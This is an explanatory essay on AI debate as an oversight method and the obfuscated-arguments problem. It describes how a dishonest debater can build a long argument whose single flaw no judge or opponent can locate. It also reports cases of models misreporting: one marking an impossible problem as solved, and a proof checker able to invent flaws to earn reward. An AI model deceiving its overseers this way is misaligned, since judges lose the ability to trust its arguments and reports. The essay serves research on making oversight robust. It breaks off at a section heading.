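# Judging rules that penalize arguments no one can verify in AI debate

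## The problem: an argument that must be wrong, with a flaw nobody can find

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that their human supervisors cannot answer or check unaided. Two AI systems argue for competing answers before a judge who knows less than they do, and the training process rewards the one the judge picks as the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to address a limit of ordinary human feedback. A person can tell whether a simulated robot has done a good backflip without being able to program one, but may miss the flaw that ruins a long research plan. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its claim might be bogus, so the first system needs a chance to reply, and the exchange continues until a human has enough information to decide.

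In the basic game, two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to choose whoever said "the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum. Because human time is expensive, a model that predicts human verdicts can replace the human judge in most debates.

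A single debate transcript proves little about which answer is right. Elizabeth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, told Daniel Filan on his podcast AXRP in 2021 that a win is evidence for an answer only if the opponent played reasonably and raised the criticisms that mattered. The method uses the verdict as a reward in training. If honest answers win more often than dishonest ones, training should push both systems towards honest answers, and afterwards a user can ask the question without running a debate. Irving and colleagues base the whole method on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but they add that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

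### One path down the tree

The full justification for an answer can be enormous. We can picture it as a tree, with the disputed claim at the top and a handful of subclaims below it that together should establish it. Researchers call this split a decomposition. Each subclaim has its own decomposition, and so on down to leaves small enough for the judge to check directly.

In a recursive debate, one debater breaks a claim into subclaims and the other picks one to attack. The debate then moves to that subclaim and leaves the others unexamined. After enough rounds, the judge rules on a single leaf of this tree of subclaims, and that ruling settles the original question.

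Irving and colleagues show how this works with prime numbers. Alice states how many primes there are below some large number x. She must also state how many there are below x/2, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two half-counts is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count and Alice splits it again, until they disagree only about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can test. For a range of a billion numbers this takes about thirty rounds, and the judge only has to add and do one primality check.

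One path can stand in for the whole tree because Bob chooses it, and he wants to win. If he knows where the lies are and heads for the weakest leaf he can find, and that leaf turns out to be sound, then the rest of the tree is probably sound too. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where an amateur who cannot assess a single professional move can still watch one game to the end, count the score, and learn something about which player is better.

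In theory, debate greatly extends what a judge can decide. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge restricted to polynomial time (roughly, one whose workload stays manageable as questions get longer) can use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it has to run. But the proof assumes that the debaters play optimally and have unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting game, Bob has to know which half-count is wrong, and over a large range that means counting the primes himself. If he cannot, he can only pick a half at random.

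### Debates about icebergs

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested the method with people in all the roles. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes the set-up. Two people who understood the physics stood in for highly capable AI systems. The honest debater defended the correct answer and never misled, while the dishonest debater defended a clearly worse answer. The judge was not an expert and had at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The questions came from a book called *Thinking Physics* and need careful understanding but little mathematics. One is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts.

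The team first planned statistical comparisons with a judge who saw no debate, but later wanted more than a statistical edge. They wanted a game in which honesty had a clear and systematic advantage and judges found the correct answer more than 90% of the time. Free-form argument did not achieve this. The dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, and steered the exchange away from the weak parts of the case. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably cope with these tactics.

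So the team wrote stricter rules. Both debaters in each round made an argument of two to four claims in at most 250 characters and raised objections to the other's argument. One contested objection became the topic of the next round. The judge decided who won the last round, and that debater won the debate.

The stricter format exposed a new trick, which was to shift the meaning of a word between rounds. In one debate "the iceberg" meant the ice alone when that was convenient and the ice plus its air bubble when it was not. The team answered with cross-examination, in which a debater puts questions to a copy of the opponent saved at the moment of the original statement. The copy does not know where the debate went afterwards, so it cannot tailor its answer. (Nobody can copy a human debater, so the experimenters approximated this with teammates or by backtracking.)

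These repairs did not solve the problem of very large arguments. Under the team's rules, the judge had to assume that an argument was correct if the other debater could not point to a flaw in it. A dishonest debater could therefore make a very large argument with a small flaw somewhere in it. The honest debater might be certain that the argument contained an error and still lose because they could not find it.

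Later in 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* introduced the term still used for this, "obfuscated argument". It means an argument for a false conclusion whose flaw neither debater can locate, though both may know there is one. A few bad steps are enough to make the argument fail, but it is so large that checking steps at random will probably not find one. If the judge asks about any particular step, the best truthful reply the honest debater can give is that it has a small chance of being wrong.

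Barnes and Christiano also describe how a dishonest debater can build such an argument. The debater starts from the answer they have to defend and looks for a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge grants it. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and repeats the procedure on each part. After many repetitions, they are either defending something that happens to be true or relying on many false premises that together make the false answer easy to defend. Cross-examination does not help because the debater never plants an error at a known spot, so there is no secret to extract and no inconsistency to expose.

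They built trees of this kind for an iceberg problem, a train on a circular track, and a ball on a string. They report that at the early branch points of each tree, it is unclear which half contains the mistake, and that looking over every node seems to be the only way to find it. As far as they could tell, they could have built one for every physics question they had been studying.

Barnes and Christiano's central claim is that an obfuscated argument looks nearly the same to the judge as an honest one. An honest debater with a true conclusion may also need an argument that a few errors would defeat and that is too long for anyone to search. A dishonest opponent can then claim that it contains enough errors to defeat it, while admitting that it can't find them. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says the chance of a fatal flaw is low enough to trust it,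 and another who says the chance is too high. Inspecting individual steps helps little, because every step the judge inspects is correct in the honest argument and almost every one is correct in the obfuscated argument. Both arguments are unverifiable, meaning that the debaters and the judge lack the resources to fully check or refute them.

Barnes and Christiano looked for signs that would distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones and found none they trusted. An obfuscated argument does not reflect how the dishonest debater came to hold a view, but an honest expert often reaches an answer through intuition and shortcuts and then has to write a quite different argument for a layperson. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every one of many steps, just as obfuscated ones do. The problem arises only if the honest debater also cannot persuade the judge that the other side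 would have found a flaw in the honest argument had there been one. In the comments under the post, Barnes allowed that an expert might well find an obfuscated argument suspicious, but it is hard to pass that suspicion on to the judge. For example, a physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may feel that an approach makes things needlessly messy, but a debate gives them no good way to prove it to someone who has solved none.

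The experiments established less than their frequent citation suggests. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that debaters can make arguments whose flaws nobody can find. They had come up with a number of such arguments, "eyeballed them", and judged that a practised debater could get good at it. They had not systematically shown the argument trees to other experts to see who could find the error. The evidence that obfuscation is easy in ordinary language is therefore the considered opinion of a few people who had spent a long time on these debates. The case that obfuscation is possible at all is stronger. Geoffrey Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that optimal play might be computationally infeasible for real debaters, and two examples from Barnes and Christiano show what follows when it is.

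### A factor nobody can find

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has published. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself.

The honest debater says that the number N is composite, which can be shown without producing a factor. Barnes and Christiano don't name their test, but Fermat's is easy to describe: if N is prime and does not divide a, then a^(N−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. A single such a that gives any other remainder proves that N is composite, and a computer can do the calculation quickly. The honest debater reports the result of such a test and supports it with two subclaims, that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test is always right when it identifies a number as composite.

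The dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 has no prime factors. They choose a number X and offer two subclaims of their own: there is no prime factor less than X, and there is no prime factor greater than X. They pick X so that, as far as either debater can tell, the two are equally likely to be true. (Read literally, the example needs a small repair. One of the two primes lies below the square root of RSA-2048 and the other above it, so an X between them makes both subclaims false, and the honest debater wins by objecting to either. If the debaters agree to look only at numbers up to the square root, exactly one prime factor lies in the range and exactly one subclaim is false.)

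The honest debater now knows that one of the two subclaims is wrong but not which one. If they could reliably tell, they could also tell after every later split. The range up to the square root contains about 2^1024 numbers, and each correct choice halves it, so about a thousand correct choices would find a factor of RSA-2048. This is the prime-counting game with a Bob who has ordinary computing power.

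The dishonest debater makes the same complaint in return. They are sure there is a mistake somewhere in the proof that the primality test works, but they don't know which step it is in. When the debaters expand both arguments further, each argument reaches the same stand-off, where one debater calls a step correct and the other calls it probably correct, with a small chance of error. The only difference is that the honest debater's step is always correct, while the dishonest debater's step is wrong on the very rare occasions when the path hits the factor.

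Barnes and Christiano do not believe that this example would defeat a real debate. The two arguments look nothing like each other. The honest debater could probably convince the judge that a mistake in a proof about a primality test is much easier to find than a factor of a 617-digit number, and judges could learn to refuse arguments that depend on a hard search. A reader of the post asked why the judge could not verify the whole honest proof. In this case the judge probably could, since Barnes told Filan that the proof would not be very long. The physics debates are harder because both sides make the same kinds of claim, about forces, volumes and energy. Barnes said she might notice that an argument in mechanics looked fishy, but would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like in quantum physics. A judge whose debaters know far more than the judge does is in the same position.

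### One false leaf in 1,024

In an appendix Barnes and Christiano drop the subject matter altogether and build an obfuscated argument out of pure logic. The dishonest debater has to defend a false statement F. They choose a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, as far as anyone in the debate can tell, and make two claims:

- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F, that is, "if A, then F"

If both are true, F follows, so the honest debater has to attack one of the claims rather than the reasoning. In logic, an implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, claim (2) is false exactly when A is true. So exactly one of the two claims is false, and knowing which one requires knowing whether A is true.

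The dishonest debater then supports each claim in the same manner. For (1) they choose another even-odds statement B, and for (2) an even-odds statement C:

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

If A is true, then (1.1) and (1.2) are both true, because an implication with a true second part is always true. The false claim is then (2.1) if C is true and (2.2) if C is false. If A is false, then A ⇒ F is true, so (2.1) and (2.2) are both true, and the false claim is either (1.1) or (1.2), depending on B. Exactly one of the four claims is therefore false, and each has a one in four probability of being the false one.

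The same thing happens at every later split. Write X for any claim that needs support and B for a fresh even-odds statement:

| Case | B ⇒ X | (B ⇒ X) ⇒ X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X is true | true | true |
| X is false, B is true | false | true |
| X is false, B is false | true | false |

A true claim splits into two true claims, and a false claim splits into one true claim and one false claim. If the debater starts from one false claim, the number of false claims therefore stays at one while the number of leaves doubles each round. Barnes and Christiano write out two rounds and note that the debater can go on to any depth. Ten rounds would give 2^10 = 1,024 leaves, only one of them false.

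To reach the false leaf, the honest debater has to make ten correct choices in a row and can only guess at each one, so they will succeed in one debate out of 1,024 on average. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise says the opponent can do no better than random guessing, and calls the search for a remedy an area of active research. Extra checking by the judge barely helps. A judge who could test ten random leaves with certainty would find the false one about 1% of the time, and would need to test 512 leaves for an even chance. The other 99% of the time, all ten leaves would be true, as they would be in an honest argument with 1,024 true leaves, so the judge could not tell the two arguments apart.

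The construction shows how a single certain error can be spread across many steps until no individual step looks doubtful. It is a limited model of real debates because its leaves are nested implications, which get no easier to judge as the tree deepens, whereas debaters in a recursive debate are trying to reach something simple. The physics trees addressed whether someone can spread out an error this way while also making the leaves plausible and easy to read.

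Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust a large argument only if a random search would find a flaw whenever the argument is wrong. That holds when the argument is small enough to search, or when it is robust enough to be correct unless it contains many flaws. Limiting the debaters to polynomial time shrinks the class of problems that debate can solve from PSPACE to MA, the class of claims with a reasonably short proof that a checker using random numbers can verify. They think many important decisions don't meet these conditions. An expert can often be justified in being 90% confident in an answer without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could verify step by step.

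### Two ways for the judge to be wrong

A judge who can't verify an argument may accept a false claim (a false acceptance) or reject a true one (a false rejection). The verdict sets the reward, so debaters learn from either error if the judge makes it regularly. They learn to obfuscate when false claims are accepted, and when true ones are rejected they learn to avoid true answers that take a long argument to defend, which are the answers people wanted debate to produce.

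The 2019 rule counts an unrefuted argument as correct, so it accepts some flawed arguments. The opposite rule, under which an argument loses once the opponent alleges a flaw that nobody can find, would stop obfuscated arguments but would also let a dishonest debater defeat any honest argument that is long enough. If obfuscated and honest arguments look almost identical to the judge, no rule based only on what the judge sees can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

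A solution matters beyond the theory of debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer might argue that a debate-trained research agent is safe, and a key assumption is that there are no obfuscated arguments. A successful obfuscated argument would make the debate's verdict differ from that of the full tree it is supposed to stand in for. According to the paper, such an argument lets the dishonest debater force a draw in classic debate. The blog version from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, calls it a winning strategy instead. Which description fits depends on the default verdict, which the judge returns when neither side has settled the question. Barnes told Filan that her team worried about forced draws just as much as about dishonest wins, since a method whose debates always end in draws is unusable.

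Three families of rule try to do better by penalizing a side for making an argument nobody can check. A checkability objection lets a debater object that the opposing argument can't be checked, without pointing to a particular error. A burden of proof on the longer argument means that the side that needs more steps loses whatever remains unresolved. A default to uncertainty has the judge return a draw or a stated probability when neither side has settled the question. Two formal protocols pursue the same idea with proofs. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) presents one that rejects arguments whose decompositions are too unstable to trust. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents another, in which a debater loses if the opponent shows that the debater's decomposition is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims.

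## What a judge can infer when no flaw is shown

Any rule that penalizes unverifiable arguments must settle how much more a judge should trust an argument when the opponent has had the chance to attack it and has shown no flaw. That depends on how likely the opponent was to show a flaw if there was one.

Let s be the chance, before the debate, that the argument is sound, meaning that it contains no error serious enough to sink it. Let d be the chance that the opponent would exhibit a flaw if the argument had one. Assume for now that the judge never falls for a bogus objection to a sound argument. Silence can then come about in two ways: the argument is sound, which has probability s, or it is flawed and the opponent failed to show it, which has probability (1 − s)(1 − d). By Bayes' rule, the chance that the argument is sound after silence is

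s / (s + (1 − s)(1 − d))

How much the judge can infer from an opponent's silence depends on d. In a made-up example, s = 0.5 and the argument has 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is bad if the argument is flawed. If the opponent checks 50 steps at random, d = 0.05, and silence raises the judge's confidence that the argument is sound from 50% to about 51%. If the opponent finds 90% of flaws, silence raises it to about 91%. The two debates may look the same to the judge, who sees a long argument and an opponent who shows no error.

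If the opponent shows no flaw, the odds that the argument is sound rise by a factor of 1/(1 − d), where d is the share of flaws the opponent catches. That factor is 1.05 for the weak opponent and 10 for the strong one. To go from even odds to a 99% probability that the argument is sound, the judge needs an opponent who catches about 99% of flaws.

Even odds may be a generous starting point. Barnes and Christiano drew some honest argument trees to compare with their obfuscated ones. The trees already had around 30 nodes with less than half of each expanded, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident at the leaves to side with the honest debater. They thought that requirement was probably unreasonable. If 30 independent steps each have a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 74%. At 96% per step, it is 29%.

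A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran an AI error-finding system called OSVerify on eleven mathematics preprints from OpenAI. It found mistakes in all eleven that human experts confirmed, but the main conclusions still held after the corrections. For simplicity, the calculations below assume that flawed arguments are for false claims.

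### Looking again

The obvious way to raise d is to look more often. If each look has an independent 5% chance of catching the flaw, 45 looks catch it 90% of the time.

DeepSeek has trained a model on this inference. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) needed correctness labels for large numbers of new proofs, so they ran many independent AI analyses of each proof and used further AI checks to confirm or dismiss any reported issue. If no analysis found a legitimate issue, they labelled the proof fully correct. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and they report that the labels agreed well with expert judgment.

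Repeated failures to find a flaw are weaker evidence that none exists when the reviews aren't independent. Nie and colleagues describe a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years. OSVerify found a mistake in the draft that human readers and twelve rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had missed. If each AI round had independently had an even chance of catching the mistake, the chance of all twelve missing it would have been about 1 in 4,000. This is one case, and we hear about it because the reviews failed, so we can't use it to estimate how often reviews fail. Still, it suggests that repeated reviews can miss the same mistake for the same reason. Barnes told Filan that the two sides in a debate should probably be copies of one model. Such copies are likely to miss the same flaws.

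Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, partly measure how often an answer is wrong when no critic has shown a flaw in it. In their benchmark, models answer mathematics questions that other models wrote, and an answer counts as correct unless a critic produces a specific objection that holds up. Among 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question, a stronger model judged that 160 (about 4%) contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The rate was 14–18% for pairs that included the old GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of frontier models from late 2025. This test misses cases where two surviving answers agree but are both wrong. Marro and colleagues say that survival shows only that an answer withstood scrutiny, and that they could not tell from an unrefuted answer whether the question was easy or the critic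 had missed a real error.

### How sure the judge has to be

The formula gives a probability, and the judge still has to turn it into a verdict. Let A be the cost of a false acceptance and R the cost of a false rejection, and let p be the chance that the argument is sound. Accepting costs (1 − p)A on average and rejecting costs pR. Accepting is therefore the better choice when

p > A / (A + R)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. It rises to 90% if a false acceptance is nine times as bad as a false rejection, and to 99% if it is 99 times as bad. At the 90% threshold, the judge in the example should accept the argument that survived the strong opponent (91%) and reject the one that survived fifty spot checks (51%). If the judge starts from even odds, the opponent has to find more than 1 − R/A of all flaws for the judge to accept, which here is 89%.

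The right ratio depends on how the verdict will be used. Nie and colleagues want AI to filter candidate proofs before human experts read them. Correct proofs of hard results are rare and discarding one is a serious loss, so they cap the false rejection rate, for instance at 5%, and then try to reject as many invalid proofs as possible. Someone using debate to vet the plans of a possibly dangerous AI system would probably want to cap the false acceptance rate instead.

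Moving the threshold doesn't make the judge better at telling good arguments from bad. Nie and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak open model from OpenAI, for sixteen verdicts on each candidate solution to problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate mathematics competition, and rejected a solution if enough of the verdicts were negative. This caught 45.5% of the invalid solutions with false rejections capped at 10%, 38.4% with a 5% cap, and none when no false rejections were allowed. Taking more votes helped at first, then stopped helping.

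### What no verdict rule can do

This reflects a general limit. If the debaters' behaviour is fixed, debates over true claims produce transcripts with some probability distribution P, and debates over false claims produce them with some distribution Q. The statistical distance D between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of transcripts.

A verdict rule picks a set T of transcripts to accept. It accepts true claims at rate P(T) and false claims at rate Q(T), and by the definition of D these two rates differ by at most D. (A judge who sometimes tosses a coin is averaging over rules like this, so randomness does not help.) The false rejection rate is 1 − P(T) and the false acceptance rate is Q(T), so

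false acceptance rate + false rejection rate ≥ 1 − D

Go back to the argument with 1,024 leaves, one of them false, and a judge who tests ten leaves at random. If the honest argument looks the same apart from having no false leaf, the transcripts differ only when the judge happens to hit the false one, so D is 10/1,024, or about 1%. The judge can choose how to treat a debate in which all ten leaves pass:

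| Verdict when all ten leaves pass | False claims accepted | True claims rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept | 99% | 0% |
| Toss a coin | 49.5% | 50% |
| Reject | 0% | 100% |

A stricter judge moves down the table, and the two errors always add up to at least 99%. In the simple model behind the formula, only an exhibited flaw can distinguish the transcripts, so D equals d. In that model, the opponent's ability to find flaws limits how much a judge can gain from any verdict rule.

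The bound assumes a judge who can spot any difference between transcripts, which real judges can't do. A complete written argument with one false step is a different text from a sound one, so D may be close to 1 even though nobody involved can tell the two apart. A better procedure can therefore sometimes reduce both errors at once by making an existing difference easier to detect.

Nie and colleagues found such a case with gpt-oss-120b. On a set of research-level proofs, they measured how well its scores separated valid solutions from invalid ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.68, but when they gave it one proposed error and asked whether that error was real and fatal, it scored 0.90. These scores are for different tasks, but OSVerify takes advantage of the gap between them. One component searches for possible errors in the whole solution and then in smaller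 and smaller pieces, and another checks each candidate. On the Putnam solutions, with the same model and the same 5% cap, OSVerify rejected 70.4% of the invalid solutions, compared with 38.4% for voting. (They picked the thresholds on the test set itself, which inflates both results.) All of this depends on someone naming the error, which neither debater can do with an obfuscated argument.

### Convincing the judge that a flaw would have turned up

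The formula takes d as given, but the judge has to estimate it, usually in a subject the judge doesn't understand. The honest debater therefore has to convince the judge that d is high, and Barnes and Christiano list three ways this can fail.

The opponent may be unable to find flaws in arguments of this sort, in which case d is low and an honest debater can't claim otherwise. Barnes and Christiano mention that people have believed incorrect proofs for years. Even when the answer is right, the argument written for the judge may have little to do with how the AI system reached it, and then neither copy of the system could reliably find an error in the argument.

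The opponent may be strong without the honest debater knowing it. Suppose the debater can report only an even chance that the opponent is the strong one from the example (d = 0.9) and an even chance that it is the weak one (d = 0.05). The judge has to average over the two, so when no flaw is shown, the probability that the argument is sound rises from 50% to 66%. If the judge knew that the opponent was strong, it would rise to 91%.

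Or the honest debater may know that the opponent would probably find any flaw, but be unable to show the judge why, like the physicist with a feel for messy approaches. Even if the opponent would catch 95% of flaws, a dishonest debater would say the same about an obfuscated argument, so the assurance alone shouldn't persuade the judge. The RSA-2048 debate is easier because the honest debater can explain why a mistake would be easy to find.

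One possible remedy is for the judge to measure d by planting errors in sound arguments and counting how many the opponent finds, though none of these papers proposes this. I expect the result would be too high, because whoever plants an error knows where it is, while even the author of an obfuscated argument does not know where its flaw lies.

### Noticing a flaw and being able to show it

To show a flaw, the opponent has to notice that something is wrong and then point to it in a way the judge can confirm. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument has done only the first. In 2022, OpenAI researchers started measuring how often AI systems notice a flaw but don't point it out in a way a judge can confirm.

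Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained GPT-3-style language models to do a task, predict whether an answer had flaws, and write critiques of answers. They then had a model produce two answers and chose between them using either the model's own prediction of which was flawed or its critiques, with a human judging how serious each critique was. If the predictions pick better answers than the critiques do, the model has information about quality that its critiques leave out.

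Predictions did better on summaries and a logic puzzle, while critiques did better on six-digit addition and a reading comprehension test. On summaries the gap stayed about the same as models got larger, and Saunders and colleagues concluded that large models may still have relevant knowledge that they can't or don't articulate. They also noted that a model might instead recognize a particular human labeller's writing style and guess that this person's answers tend to have flaws, without having detected any.

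Much stronger models still sometimes reject an invalid proof without correctly identifying its error. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 AI-written proofs at university level and had experts mark the errors. GPT-5.5 on its highest setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% when its explanation also had to match what the experts had found. The average drop across the models tested was 12.3 points. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 37.9% of the invalid proofs but explained nearly all of those correctly (35.0% of all invalid proofs).

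Suppose we use GPT-5.5's two figures as d in the formula and ignore its false alarms. When no flaw is shown, an argument that started at even odds then has a 79% chance of being correct with the first figure and 69% with the second. The second is closer to a debate judge's situation, because a bare claim that the proof is wrong gives the judge nothing to check. Ordinary errors are probably easier to catch than the ones in this data, because Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which an AI checker gave inconsistent verdicts. But a dishonest debater would try to make errors impossible to find, which nobody did with these proofs. The gap between the two figures also doesn't consist entirely of flaws the model knew about but didn't explain, because a model that rejects a bad proof for a bad reason may just have been lucky.

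Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, looked for hidden knowledge more directly. They inserted an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the written reasoning of small open models and let them continue. On school-level word problems, models from the DeepSeek-R1 family left the error uncorrected in their reasoning but still reached the right final answer in 55–78% of cases. They corrected it openly in fewer than 6%. Phan and colleagues take this as evidence that the models detect the error internally without stating it. But when the models reasoned without interference, the pattern appeared in under 2% of cases. I would not extend this finding to large models and errors that nobody planted.

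A model can also state a flaw and then fail to act on it. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) includes a problem about a beam resting on a bed that can push but never pull, with a gauge reading that contradicts the rest of the problem. GPT-6 Astra pointed out the contradiction and replied that it could not solve the problem. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote that the gauge was inconsistent with the stated model, but it still returned a solution and marked the problem as solved. In a debate, this failure would matter less than not mentioning the flaw, because the judge could still read the objection.

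Some errors are hard to show because, unlike a contradiction or an invented fact, they don't appear in the text. In *Critical or Compliant* (2025), missing steps were the hardest kind of error for both models and people to detect. Prompting models to look for omissions traded sensitivity against specificity, which is the same trade-off the judge faces between its two errors.

Training can narrow the gap if it rewards the checker for reporting real flaws. DeepSeek rewarded its first proof checker for matching the experts' scores, and Shao and colleagues realized that it could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the flaws. They added a second model to check whether the reported issues existed and justified the score. The second model's average rating of the checker's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores.

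### When the debaters know the rule in advance

The analysis so far has treated the debaters' behaviour as fixed, but training changes it. This is the best argument for penalizing unverifiable arguments, even though in any single debate the penalty only trades one error for another.

Suppose a rule makes every unverifiable argument lose, and an honest debater would at first defend 100 true claims with such arguments (the numbers here are invented). The rule initially rejects all 100. If 60 of the claims also have an argument that the judge can check, and training leads the debater to find it, the rule ends up rejecting only 40. It still rejects every obfuscated argument for a false claim. This improvement is consistent with the bound because the transcripts have changed, which has increased the distance between them.

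DeepSeek used a somewhat similar rule to train a model that writes proofs. A checker gave a proof full marks only if it justified every step clearly, and half marks if the logic was sound but the proof had minor errors or left out details. The model also had to grade its own proofs, and about a quarter of its reward depended on grading them accurately. Without this training, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the checker easily found flaws. The final model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, and on problems it didn't fully solve, it usually identified the real gaps in its proofs. These results are encouraging, but they tell us little about claims whose only known justification is extremely long, because competition problems have proofs that a person can write down in an exam.

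*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, a 1986 paper by the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, analyses when a sceptical audience can make interested parties reveal the truth. In the basic case, a seller knows the quality of a product and can prove it or keep quiet, but can't forge a proof. Suppose quality runs from 1 to 10 and a sceptical buyer assumes the worst about anything the seller leaves out. A seller with a 10 will prove it, since silence would lump the product in with worse ones. The buyer can then infer that a silent seller has a 9 at best, so a seller with a 9 will prove that too, and so on down the scale until only a seller with a 1 has nothing to gain by speaking.

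Milgrom and Roberts also considered cases with several interested parties. If the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, the decision-maker may need much less sophistication, because some party will want to reveal whatever another wants to hide. The original hope for AI debate was similar.

The result depends on the parties being able to prove what they know, and on the audience knowing that they can. Suppose instead that only a fraction q of true claims come with a proof that the debater can produce, and that false claims never do. If a debater offers no proof, the chance that the claim is true is

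s(1 − q) / (s(1 − q) + (1 − s))

If half of all claims are true (s = 0.5) and 90% of the true ones are proven (q = 0.9), an unproven claim has a 9% chance of being true, and the judge is right to be suspicious. If only 10% of the true ones are proven (q = 0.1), that chance is 47%, so the missing proof is almost no evidence against the claim, and a judge who rejects every unproven claim rejects 90% of the true ones. The debaters' opposed interests don't make the missing proof more informative, because the honest debater in an obfuscated debate wants to reveal the flaw but doesn't know where it is.

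A penalty can change what debaters disclose and how hard they look for a proof. Barnes suggested to Filan that AI systems trained on debate might learn to keep their reasoning in a form they can explain. People may discard their reasoning only because keeping it has rarely been useful. But she also described a kind of knowledge for which this wouldn't work. A model may rely on a rule of thumb because the rule did well throughout training. To justify this in a debate, the model would have to report how well the rule did on particular parts of the data. An efficient model will have discarded that record, so a penalty in the debate can't make the model disclose it.

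## Letting a debater object that an argument cannot be checked

An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument knows that it contains an error, but can't use this knowledge under rules that count only located errors. Allowing the debater to object that the argument cannot be checked would change that.

The rules Barnes and colleagues wrote in 2019 come close to letting a debater object that an argument cannot be checked. Debaters could object to the overall structure of the opponent's argument as well as to particular claims. The opponent could concede an objection, which then became part of the argument, or challenge it and risk having to debate it in the next round. At the end, the judge decided whether the last disputed claim was more accurate and helpful with the objection attached than without.

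A debater could file "nobody can check this" as an objection to overall structure, but the 2019 rules give the judge no standard for ruling on it. One possible rule, made up here to show what someone would have to specify, runs like this:

1. Once both arguments are on the table, either debater may object, once, that the other's argument can't be checked.
2. The objector has to explain why an error in it would be hard to find, and may add independent evidence that its conclusion is false.
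3. The other side may offer a shorter version, explain why an error would have come to light, or reply that the objector's own argument is no easier to check.
4. The judge upholds or dismisses the objection.
5. If the judge upholds it, the argument loses, or counts for less, or its author has to replace it with one the judge can check.

Each step could be changed. For example, someone other than a debater could raise the objection. Barnes told Filan that a debate could have monitors who watch for anything suspicious, and that its organizers could ban whole styles of argument. A monitor has no stake in the verdict but probably knows less about the subject than the debaters do.

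Step 2 matters most because the objection "this argument can't be checked" can mean two things. It can mean that the debaters and the judge lack the resources to check the argument. This is true of every unverifiable argument, including the honest ones, so a dishonest debater can truthfully say it about a long, correct argument. If the judge upholds objections on this basis, an objection will defeat every correct argument that is long enough. The objection can also mean that the argument hides an error. This is true only of flawed arguments, but it is much harder to establish. If the judge requires it, the honest debater needs evidence of an error that nobody can find.

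The choice in step 5 mostly affects true arguments:

| If the judge upholds the objection | Obfuscated argument | True argument that has a checkable version | True argument that has none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The argument loses | Loses | Loses, unless the debater used the checkable version from the start | Loses |
| The judge discounts it | Loses if the discount is large enough | Loses if the discount is large enough | Loses if the discount is large enough |
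| Its author must supply a checkable version | Loses when the attempts run out | Survives, at the cost of another round | Loses |

Discounting an argument after an objection differs from ignoring the objection or rejecting the argument only if the debaters' scores depend on the judge's exact probability. Suppose the objection lowers the judge's confidence in the argument from 90% to 70%. A judge who accepts anything above 50% still accepts the argument, while one who requires 80% now rejects it.

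Demanding a checkable version of an argument is gentler on honest debaters than making them lose immediately, since they often don't find their best argument first. Barnes and Christiano drew an honest argument tree for a problem about three icebergs and noted that the honest side would probably lose if the judge had to rule on one of its nodes. The debater would have to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg, including gravity and buoyancy in both water and air. A rule of immediate loss would give them no chance to do this. The number of attempts must be limited, though, because an obfuscating debater can respond to the demand with another obfuscated argument. The strictest version of the demand would require each side to write out its whole argument, which is possible only if the argument is short enough.

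### A debate about whether the argument is obfuscated

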